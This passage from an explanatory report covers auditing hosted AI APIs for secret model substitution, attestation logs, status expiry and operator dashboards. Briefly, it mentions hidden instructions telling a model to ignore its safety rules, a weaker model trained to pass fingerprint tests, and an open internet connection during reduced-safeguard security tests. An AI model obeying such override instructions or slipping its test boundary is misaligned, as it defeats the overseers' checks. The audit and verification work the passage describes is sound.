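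With so few answers, a D of 1.5 could easily be due to chance. The tester can check this by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two new sets and recalculating D, then repeating the process many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the tester flags the service. This rule sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The test's power is the chance of flagging a service that has changed the model.

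In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The companies have probably changed their software since then. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no company saw the results before publication.

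Comparing text position by position makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

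The test is also weak when a provider uses a different model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from the original. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected it only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy supplied every answer.

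### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A provider might also notice if a tester sends the same prompt ten times. Zhu and colleagues' test needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, so its requests can look like ordinary traffic. The tester generates 100 more answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.

The trusted copy then scores all 101 answers. At each point in an answer, it ranks every possible token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. A high score means the answer contains many unlikely tokens. If the service's answer scores higher than 62 of the 100 local ones, its position is 0.62, and a random draw settles any ties.

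If the service runs the same model, its answers should fall evenly between 0 and 1. The tester sorts the positions for n prompts into order, r₁ to rₙ, and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ ]²

With four prompts, evenly spaced positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these, so ω² is only about 0.02. Positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give an ω² of 0.61, because all four answers are more unusual than most of the local ones.

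Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test and varied the share of substituted answers from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the test's power was 39% to 64% against 4-bit quantization, depending on the model, but only 5% to 13% against 8-bit quantization. Hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with an average power of 86% to 90%. The researchers haven't tried the test against a provider who knows how it works.

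### Counting the answers that stay odd

Honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own temperatures, add default system prompts or penalise repeated words, usually without telling anyone. A test that compares a service with one fixed setup may therefore flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) is designed to allow for these differences and still detect a provider that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model.

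The test has three steps.

**Score each answer.** The tester runs the claimed model over the finished answer. The surprise of a token is sₜ = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens are more surprising. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprise to expect at that position, Hₜ, and its variance, σₜ². The answer's score at temperature T is

z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

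The three tokens in the first section's example had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 1. Their surprises are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with an expected value of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42. If the model makes this choice 20 times, the expected total surprise is 16.7, with a standard deviation of 2.9. An answer that uses the three tokens 13, 5 and 2 times has a total of 17.2 and scores 0.2, which is ordinary. An answer that uses them 9, 4 and 7 times has a total of 26.2 and scores 3.3.

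**Fit one temperature to the whole batch.** The tester tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

T̂ = the T that minimises | Σᵣ zᵣ(T) |

where r runs over the answers. Suppose an honest provider uses a temperature of 1.5 in the three-token example. Scored at temperature 1, its answers would average about 1.1, and roughly one in 20 would score above 3. Scoring them at 1.5 brings the average back to zero. A few answers from another model barely affect the fit, however. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the answers moved the average fitted temperature only from 0.498 to 0.567.

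**Count the answers that remain odd.** K is the number of answers that score above 3 at the fitted temperature:

K = number of answers with zᵣ(T̂) > 3

To set the limit for K, the tester generates honest answers locally under 16 to 19 setups, including different temperatures, penalties and a default system prompt. The tester finds the count that only 5% of honest batches exceed under each setup, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7, so 8 odd answers out of 200 would raise an alarm.

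Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9% per audit, and false alarms would accumulate if a customer repeated the audit. When the setups didn't include repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits of short answers.

They then simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers. The table gives the test's power with 200 requests. The short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature of 0.5, while the long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

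| Claimed model | Actual source of 10% of answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | **0.00** |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
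| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three failures involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the claimed model. With long answers from the developer's platform, the test detected nothing at 10% substitution, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. Even when 25% of the answers came from the old version, the power was at most 0.07.

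An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. Under the same rule for setting limits, the two older tests had no power to detect 10% substitution with each model's main substitute. This comparison may favor the newer test, because Mei and colleagues adapted the older tests themselves, and a limit loose enough to cover every honest setup suits a method designed for that purpose.

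The false-alarm figures also depend on which endpoints count as honest. The researchers judged this from what providers advertised and documented, plus a short check that each service obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 had secretly substituted a model that API-TAIL can't detect, the study would have recorded the missed substitution as a correct pass.

API-TAIL largely does not detect quantization, by design, because the setups it treats as honest include copies with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Three endpoints that openly served 4-bit Qwen models passed at least 99.7% of audits. A customer who paid for full precision would need a different test to check for it.

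### Small changes and recognisable questions

Quantization is hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort text into categories, to distinguish four models' answers from those of their 8-bit quantized copies. With 10,000 training examples per version, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Classifiers of the same kind can tell different models apart about 98% of the time.

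Ordinary exam-style benchmarks didn't reliably distinguish the versions either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on the MMLU benchmark, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. Many customers may not care about a difference that small, but the drop can be larger on other tasks. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 20.4% on a mathematics benchmark at full precision and 15.2% at 8 bits. Replay with a shared seed detected quantization much better in the previous section's tests, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

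A test also stops working if the provider can recognise it, because the provider can then answer the test questions with the right model and everything else with a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues point out. Public benchmarks are the easiest to recognise because their questions are known in advance. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing prompts from real conversations, as do Mei and colleagues. Some risk remains, so even on a sound test, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

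### Why closed models are harder to test

Most of these tests need the model's weights. The rank test uses them to generate 100 answers locally for each prompt, and API-TAIL uses them to calculate the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but these aren't always enough. When Mei and colleagues limited API-TAIL to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, its power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI reported up to 20 such probabilities in March 2025 and Anthropic reported none.

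A tester who lacks a model's weights can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using questions near the edge of the model's knowledge. The tester keeps questions that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. Across 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, but that is too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low.

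*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) repeatedly asks a model an everyday question with a one-token answer and uses the frequency of each answer as a fingerprint. A provider would struggle to prepare special responses without imitating the whole model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) estimates what share of a service's traffic goes to a model other than the claimed one and how many requests an audit needs. It also cites research in which a weaker model, after extra training, passed fingerprint tests as the claimed model.

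All these comparisons assume that the official service runs the model it claims to run. If the developer replaces a model but keeps the name, its resellers' answers will still match those of the official service. A customer who buys directly from the developer may have only the service's earlier answers for comparison.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make this comparison at about a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely next one. At low temperature, even a small change to the model greatly alters how often each of the two appears. By the formula in the first section, two tokens with equal logits each appear half the time. If an update raises one logit by 0.1, that token's share rises to only 52.5% at temperature 1, but to 73% at temperature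 0.1. The researchers found such prompts easily for most of the services they tried.

The method can show that something has changed, but not which model is running now or whether the old one was genuine. A legitimate software update could also trigger a detection. The method could still have helped operators in August 2025, when Anthropic's customers couldn't tell a fault from bad luck, but only if their requests reached the faulty servers.

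### A hidden pattern in the reasoning summary

A closed model's developer can also prepare the model for outside checks without permanently giving up its weights. Some services now show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside each answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a hidden pattern, or watermark, in this summary so that an auditor can recognise the model.

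The auditor needs trusted access to the model once, before launch. The auditor uses a secret key to assign each model in the scheme a different set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains an adapter that makes the model favour its set when it writes summaries. The provider switches on the adapter only for summaries, so the answers hardly change.

Later, anyone can send the auditor a summary and the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. The auditor counts the tokens from that model's set and calculates

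Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. Suppose genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 110 tokens from the set on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with only 62 has a Z of −6, so the named model almost certainly didn't write it in the normal way.

The experiments used four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 100% on programming and 97.5% on general questions. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The method also often detected quantization, but not reliably. For the smallest model, it caught as few as 3.6% of 8-bit substitutions.

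Shuffling sentences or deleting words barely affected detection. Rewriting the summary through another language reduced detection on mathematics to 79% on average and 57% for the worst pair. The researchers also trained substitute models to imitate the watermarked summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the forgeries passed.

This method lets outsiders test a closed model without its weights, an official service to compare with or access to the provider's logs. But it needs more cooperation than the other tests in this section, because the provider must let the auditor prepare the model and then use the adapter. It also covers only the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write the summaries and a cheaper one write the answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that ruling this out would require a further link between summary and answer, such as hardware attestation.

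## From a single check to a current status: timing, expiry and withdrawal

A check gives a result for one moment, but an operator wants to know whether the system is in order now. A provider could call a status "real-time" whether the last check was a minute or a month ago. A more useful measure is the greatest age a displayed status can reach before a newer result replaces it:

greatest age = time between checks + reporting delay + time a display keeps an old result

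Suppose a verifier checks the hospital's model every 60 minutes and publishes each result 5 minutes later, and the hospital's dashboard fetches results every 15 minutes. The result on the dashboard can then be up to 60 + 5 + 15 = 80 minutes old. Say the 1:00 check passes and the provider switches to a cheaper model at 1:01. The 2:00 check fails, and the verifier publishes the failure at 2:05. If the dashboard last fetched a result just before 2:05, it will show "verified" until almost 2:20.

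A change at a random moment would take 42.5 minutes on average to reach the dashboard (30 + 5 + 7.5). Fetching results every minute would cut the maximum age only to 66 minutes, while checking every 10 minutes would cut it to 30.

### Auditing every hour with an imperfect test

The 80-minute figure assumes that every check gives the right answer, but statistical tests sometimes miss a substitution or wrongly flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL*, which tests for an excess of odd answers, gives rates for both errors. The table applies two of its results to hourly audits of 200 long answers each, where a cheating provider replaces 10% of answers. The false-alarm rates shown are the highest found at any ordinary honest endpoint for that model.

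| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.002 | 0.069 |
| Average audits until detection | 1.4 | 1 |
| Average wait for a false alarm | 21 days | 14.5 hours |
| Average audits until two true alarms in a row | 3.5 | 2 |
| Average wait for two false alarms in a row | 29 years | 9 days |

If each audit raises an alarm with probability p, the first alarm takes 1/p audits on average. For Qwen, hourly audits would take about 1.4 hours on average to detect a substitution (1/0.69) and would raise a false alarm about every 500 hours (1/0.002). For Gemma, the first audit detects the substitution, but an honest provider would face about 1.7 false alarms a day (24 × 0.069). A hospital would probably soon stop investigating the alarms.

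The Gemma false-alarm rate comes from a single endpoint. At the other eight, the rate was at most 0.007, or one false alarm every six days. Some Qwen substitutions would take longer to detect than the average suggests. About 10% would still be undetected after two audits, and 3% after three.

A verifier could wait for two alarms in a row before changing the status. Call the average number of audits this takes E. The first alarm takes 1/p audits on average, and the verifier then runs one more. With probability 1 − p that audit is clean and the count starts again, so

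E = 1/p + 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = (1 + p)/p²

For Qwen, this rule would add about two hours to the average detection time and make false alarms extremely rare.

However, the formula assumes that errors are independent from one audit to the next, and some aren't. *API-TAIL* includes a Qwen endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged it in 79% of audits of short answers and 99% of audits of long ones. A second audit an hour later would almost always repeat the mistake, because the added prompt would still be there. Repeated audits can also keep missing the same substitution. The test couldn't detect the developer-hosted older Qwen version in long answers, so repeating it hourly wouldn't help.

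The published rates don't show how often errors cluster in time, because the simulated audits drew on a fixed collection of answers. A verifier would do better to confirm an alarm with a different kind of test, such as a replay or an attestation, that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, so hourly audits would cost less than about $1,400 a year. Scoring the answers would also take 290 to 1,170 hours of GPU time a year.

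### A public log of approved software

Attestation avoids statistical error but needs a list of approved measurements. A provider that keeps this list private can add an unreviewed version or give one customer a different list from everyone else. A transparency log makes both visible. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) recommends transparency as a complement to attestation, but cautions that it doesn't guarantee security.

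A simple log can work like the running record in measured boot, where each new entry is hashed together with the previous result. Suppose a log of three software releases has the hash 8a4f, and an outsider saves that value. When a fourth release appears, the outsider combines 8a4f with the new entry's hash and checks the result against the log's new hash. If the log's keeper has altered or deleted the second release, the two won't match.

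Many logs use a Merkle tree instead, so a phone can confirm that an entry is present without downloading the whole log. Outsiders also need to compare the hashes they see, because a dishonest keeper could show different logs to different people.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. It works like this:

1. Apple adds the measurements of all the code in a new release to a public log.
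2. A server loads the release, and its hardware attests to the code it is running.
3. When a user makes a request, the phone receives a list of a few available servers. The system that chooses them has no information about who the user is, so it can't steer a particular person to a compromised server.
4. The phone compares each server's attested measurements with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can read it.
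5. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, and outsiders can check that it has the logged measurements.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency and running the released software on a Mac. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on the service.

The phone checks the software before sending any data, but outside researchers may have to wait up to 90 days after the software enters the log to see it. Apple publishes the source code of only some components, so researchers have to study the rest in compiled form. A match with the log shows that Apple has publicly recorded the software, but not that an independent examiner has approved it.

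In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's servers, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps control of the software and maintains a separate log of the Google hardware in use. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, which reduces dependence on any single chip maker. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the software underneath the virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

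Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers were still running in parallel and that an updated security guide was due later that year.

Apple also commissions a conventional audit. EY (2026) examined how the company prepares and certifies its own servers, which a phone can't inspect. The audit covered the year to 30 April 2026, and EY signed the report on 25 June. If next year's report takes as long, the evidence in this one will be almost 14 months old by the time it is replaced. EY expressly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

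### Similar services, and what ordinary customers get

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a comparable service for personal data. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic, but its own systems check the servers' attestations. When the service launched in November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect that evidence but had not yet done so.

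Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes a service that can summarise private messages. Cloudflare, an outside company, keeps the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review that Meta commissioned, notes that the log covers hashes of the model's prompts as well as the server software. Meta lets eligible researchers examine the programs but keeps the models and prompts private, so researchers can see that a prompt has changed but not what it now contains. The log doesn't use a Merkle tree, so its reliability depends more on Cloudflare.

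These services mainly protect the privacy of people using a company's own products. A business that buys access to a model through an ordinary API usually gets much less protection. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer hardware-attested inference through their ordinary APIs, but estimates that providers could comply with a requirement to do so within two to three years. Microsoft is an exception, as Bicakci describes an Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

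### Why web certificates now expire sooner

An approval sometimes has to end early, for instance when researchers find a dangerous flaw in an approved model. Websites have faced the same problem for decades. A web certificate links a site's name to its public key, and its issuer may need to revoke it if somebody steals the private key.

Browsers could check with the issuer whether a certificate was still valid, but most connected to the site anyway if they got no response. Issuers' servers sometimes failed, and the login pages of hotel and airport networks often blocked the request, so requiring a response would have cut users off from sites with nothing wrong with them. An attacker who could intercept someone's connection to a site could often block the request too, which made the check least dependable during an attack.

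Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage even when notice of a withdrawal doesn't get through. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted in 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. With more frequent renewals, issuers also check more often who controls a site.

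Meta combines expiry with revocation and sets a different lifetime for each part of the system:

| Item | How often Meta issues a new one | When the old one expires |
|---|---|---|
| Base software for the servers | Weekly | After weeks |
| AI models | Irregularly | After months |
| List of revoked items | Every 3 hours | After 24 hours |

The server sends the revocation list along with its attestation, so the phone doesn't have to contact anyone else. The phone rejects the server if the list is missing or out of date, or if any of the software in use is on the list.

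Someone trying to keep a revoked program running could withhold new lists and keep presenting an old one until its signature expired, so the 24-hour limit matters more in that case than the three-hour schedule. Even without an attack, the delay may be longer than three hours, because Meta also says its servers refresh their lists daily.

A longer lifetime protects the service against faults. If the verifier renews a status every r hours and each renewal lasts L hours, the service can survive an outage of up to L − r hours. With Meta's figures, this is 24 − 3 = 21 hours. A four-hour status would limit misuse much more tightly, but a one-hour outage could start to interrupt the service.

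Expiry also depends on an accurate clock, since a dishonest host could turn it back to make an expired approval look current. In Meta's system, each protected virtual machine gets a signed time when it starts, then counts forward with a timer the host can't change. The phone also sends its own time, and the server uses the later of the two.

Meta controls the revocation list, which it describes as a remedy for accidental releases. An independent verifier would need its own list, or the power to stop renewing its signature, to withdraw approval over a provider's objection. The verifier should also keep a record of past approvals. Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, proposes marking a revoked approval with the general reason instead of deleting it. A hospital could then check whether the model was approved on the day it answered a question about a particular patient.

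### What to do when the status is unknown

A failed check might show that the provider has loaded the wrong weights, while a missing result might only mean that the verifier's server is down. The operator's software needs a rule for whether to keep using the AI system while a result is missing.

Neither Private Cloud Compute nor Private Processing sends data if the check can't be completed. That is easy to justify for a message summary, because the user can read the messages instead. Withholding data would do more harm in a hospital that relied on a model to spot urgent cases.

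Let q be the probability that the system has changed for the worse when its status is unknown. If B is the benefit of using a sound system for another hour and D is the damage from using a bad one, continuing is worthwhile when

(1 − q)B > qD, or q < B / (B + D)

If the damage would be 50 times the benefit, the hospital should continue only if q is below 1/51, or about 2%. If the damage would be four times the benefit, the limit rises to 20%. The hospital can't estimate q from ordinary outages alone, because an attacker has a reason to block the check if the hospital always continues without it. But if the hospital always stopped, anyone who could disable the verifier could also shut down the hospital's system.

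A compromise is to continue for a fixed period and then stop, or to continue only for low-risk tasks. The fixed period adds to the status's maximum age, so an extra hour in the first example would raise it from 80 minutes to 140. The hospital could also arrange a second verifier or have staff do the work again.

### Which updates should void an assessment

An update can end a system's status without any fault or attack. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the attested software contains the expected hashes of the model's weights, its configuration and the file that defines its tokens. The server won't load files that don't match. A new model version therefore needs new software with a new measurement, so the old version's status can't carry over to it unnoticed.

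That is a safe approach, but a verifier can't use it to work out how much testing an update needs. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes separate hashes for the weights, the sampling settings, the serving code and the rules that steer or filter the model's output, plus a signed log of changes to those rules. A verifier could then see which part had changed and keep the results that didn't depend on it.

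No general rule settles which results those are. A reasonable division might be:

| Change | What it should void | What could restore the status |
|---|---|---|
| New, fine-tuned or quantized weights | The identity claim and all test results for the model | A full set of tests |
| New system prompt | The integrity claim and any test results the prompt could affect | Repeating those tests |
| A safeguard removed, replaced or made less strict | The safeguard claim and any assessment that relied on it | A new test of the safeguard |
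| New serving software or sampling settings | The integrity claim | A comparison with the approved version on the same questions |
| A security fix to the operating system | The old reference value | A review of the fix and a new reference value |
| New tools, internet access or a riskier use | The assessment, as far as the new use is concerned | Tests under the new conditions |

A small change isn't necessarily harmless, as the one-line addition to Claude Code's system prompt showed. But repeating every test after every change would be impractical, since Meta updates its base software weekly. Somebody has to classify the changes, and a provider that did this alone would have an incentive to call most of them minor.

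Hillier lists events that would require a new record, including a change of model provider, a material change of model version, and a material change in how risky the use is. It doesn't define "material", which is the difficult part.

A new version could get its status in five steps:

1. The provider gives the verifier the new measurements and a description of what has changed, before release.
2. The verifier decides which earlier results still apply and repeats the other tests.
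3. The verifier signs a statement that links the results to the new measurements, and adds it to a public log.
4. The provider starts machines with the new version and sends new traffic to them. For a while both versions are running, so a customer has to check the machine that is actually answering.
5. The provider shuts down the old machines, and the old version's status expires or the verifier revokes it. Otherwise the provider could later return to a version with a known flaw and still pass the check.

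Urgent security fixes may have to go out before the second step is complete. A verifier could approve the new measurement immediately but show the assessment as pending, which would give operators more information than "verified" or "failed".

### OVERT and other proposed standards

*Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), or OVERT, is an open standard for showing that an organisation's AI controls ran. Its first version appeared on 25 March 2026. Under OVERT, a control such as a content filter produces signed evidence every time it runs. Only hashes and signed receipts leave the organisation, so an outside party can check the evidence without seeing prompts or answers.

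Glacis, a company that promotes the standard, summarises the standard's four levels in *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence*. "Operator" here means whoever runs the system, which may be the provider. The examples are illustrative.

| Level | Glacis's description | Example for a content filter |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Operator self-attestation | The company states that it uses the filter |
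| AAL-2 | Active runtime enforcement | The filter can block messages while the system runs |
| AAL-3 | Machine-generated, signed attestation that the operator controls | The company's own software signs a record each time the filter runs |
| AAL-4 | Independent, third-party, tamper-evident proof | An outside body attests to each record, and later changes are detectable |

Only OVERT's highest level provides the kind of independent verification this subject requires. Its first level consists of self-attestation, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence "Self-attestation is not compliant" in its principles. A buyer should ask which level a product has reached, because "OVERT" alone could describe very different evidence.

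Neither the standard's home page nor Glacis's summary names an organisation that uses OVERT.

Hillier's proposal is at an earlier stage. It is an internet draft, a working document that expires on 13 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. Its author works for Certisyn, the company named on the draft. The proposed assessment would cover how an organisation governs its AI systems and would require at least three months of evidence at the lowest level and twelve at the highest, so most of its results would be far from real-time.

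One requirement is an exception. At the highest level, an organisation that tests an AI system with reduced safeguards must check during the test that the system stays inside its intended boundary and reaches only permitted network addresses. Hillier would also require the organisation to report any escape as an incident. Such a check might have exposed the open internet connection in Anthropic's 2026 security tests while they were running, instead of months later.

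## Showing status to operators and to the public

Operators and the public need different displays of the same status. Operators often have to decide within minutes whether to keep using the system, and they can train staff and install special software. A member of the public may glance at a mark for a second and know nothing about the scheme behind it.

### What an operator has to see

Suppose the hospital's dashboard shows a green tick beside the name of its AI model. Staff can't tell from the tick whether somebody checked the model's weights or only that the server was responding, or whether the provider did the check itself. A useful display shows the exact claim that was checked, the result and its age, the name of the verifier, and what staff should do in response.

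The age shown with a result should count from the last check, not the last page refresh. Otherwise, with the hourly checks in the previous section's example, a dashboard could show "updated 1 minute ago" above a result more than an hour old.

The result needs at least three values:

| Result | What has happened | Possible causes | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Valid evidence arrived and matches the claim | The system is as described | Carry on |
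| Failed | Valid evidence arrived and contradicts the claim | Wrong weights, an unapproved update, an outdated reference value | Stop sending patient notes and call the provider |
| Unknown | No valid evidence arrived in time | A network fault, an outage at the verifier, somebody blocking the check | Continue low-risk work for a fixed period, then stop |

A display with only green and red has to show an unknown status as one or the other. Showing it as green would hide the fact that a check was blocked, and showing it as red would lead staff to assume that the next failure is only a network fault.

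### Letting software refuse the connection

Nobody has to watch a display if software can act on the status. The hospital could send all its requests through a small gateway program that works like this:

1. Before sending a patient's note, the gateway looks for a signed status for the service.
2. It checks the signature with the verifier's public key. The hospital installed this key in advance, so the provider can't sign a status for itself.
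3. It compares the connection key in the status with the key of the connection it is about to use, and the weights' hash with the approved one.
4. It checks that the status hasn't expired or been revoked.
5. If everything is in order, it sends the note. Otherwise it holds the note, records which step went wrong and tells staff.

A mismatch in step 3 means "failed". A missing, expired or wrongly signed status means "unknown", and the hospital can set a different rule for "unknown" than for "failed". Staff will sometimes need to override a refusal. The gateway can require a name and a reason, and end the override after an hour.

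Automatic refusal turns every false alarm into an outage. The API-TAIL test, which looks for odd answers, flagged one honest Gemma endpoint in 6.9% of audits. If the hospital audited that endpoint hourly and refused it after each alarm until the next audit, it would lose the service for about 100 minutes a day on average. At the 0.2% rate for Qwen, it would lose about three minutes. Automatic refusal therefore suits exact checks, such as comparing a signed hash with an approved one. A person should normally review a statistical alarm before the hospital refuses the service.

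### How many alarms people can take

Hospital monitors can produce too many alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

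Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours to study how they respond to alarms (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, 2015). No action was needed for 87.1% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99.0% of those on an ordinary ward. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. The study was observational, so a busy shift could have caused both the alarms and the delays, but the pattern is what one would expect if people learn to discount alarms that usually need no action.

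An AI status monitor could easily be as bad. If a provider is cheating during a share c of audits, the test's power is s and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

cs / (cs + (1 − c)f)

If the provider cheated during 1% of audits, 87% of alarms would be false with the Gemma figures (s = 1.00, f = 0.069), about the same as for the heart monitors. With the Qwen figures (s = 0.69, f = 0.002), 22% would be false. The Qwen test misses more cheating, but staff would have good reason to take its alarms seriously. An operator comparing monitoring services should ask about the false-alarm rate on its own kind of traffic before asking about power.

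### Mistaking one mode for another

People can also read a display correctly and still be wrong about what the system is doing. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the digits 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been less than 1,000 feet per minute. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate in four digits.

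The aircraft's panel did show the mode, but a small indicator is easy to overlook. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots as they flew a one-hour route in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at the basic flight instruments far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that the mode they had selected was on, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. The researchers designed the flight to include difficult moments for the automation, so the error rate on a routine flight is probably lower.

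AI systems also have modes, since the same model can run with more or less reasoning, with or without internet access, and with its safeguards on or off for testing. A green "verified" label could mean "right weights" in one product and "filter running" in another, which would make it ambiguous in the same way as the two digits. The label should always state which claim was verified. Because the pilots missed changes they hadn't asked for, operators should get an alert when a change happens without their request. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning in March 2026, a message at the moment of the change would have reached far more operators than a line on a settings page.

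### Seals, registers and live signals

The public can't be expected to read a dashboard. There are three main ways to show them a status, and each carries different information.

| | Seal | Searchable register | Live signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A badge on a website | A public list of tested systems | A light or broadcast that changes with the system's state |
| What it can carry | The name of a standard the system is supposed to meet | Exact version, tester, date, limits of the test, any withdrawal | What the system is doing now |
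| How to forge it | Copy the picture | Build a lookalike register, or list one system and run another | Send a false message, or replay an old one |
| How people misread it | As current, or as approval of everything the company does | As official endorsement of every system listed | As proof that the system works well |

A seal is the easiest to display but the weakest evidence, because a copy looks identical to the original and stays in place after the approval ends. People may also mistake it for government approval, a problem California addresses with a rule against implying state endorsement. A register can hold everything an expert would want, but it only helps people who consult it. A live signal can show the current status, but it needs a fresh, signed message if the sender might lie.

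The three work better together. A seal could carry a code that links to the evidence in one register entry, and the user's software could check the model that is answering against the hash in that entry.

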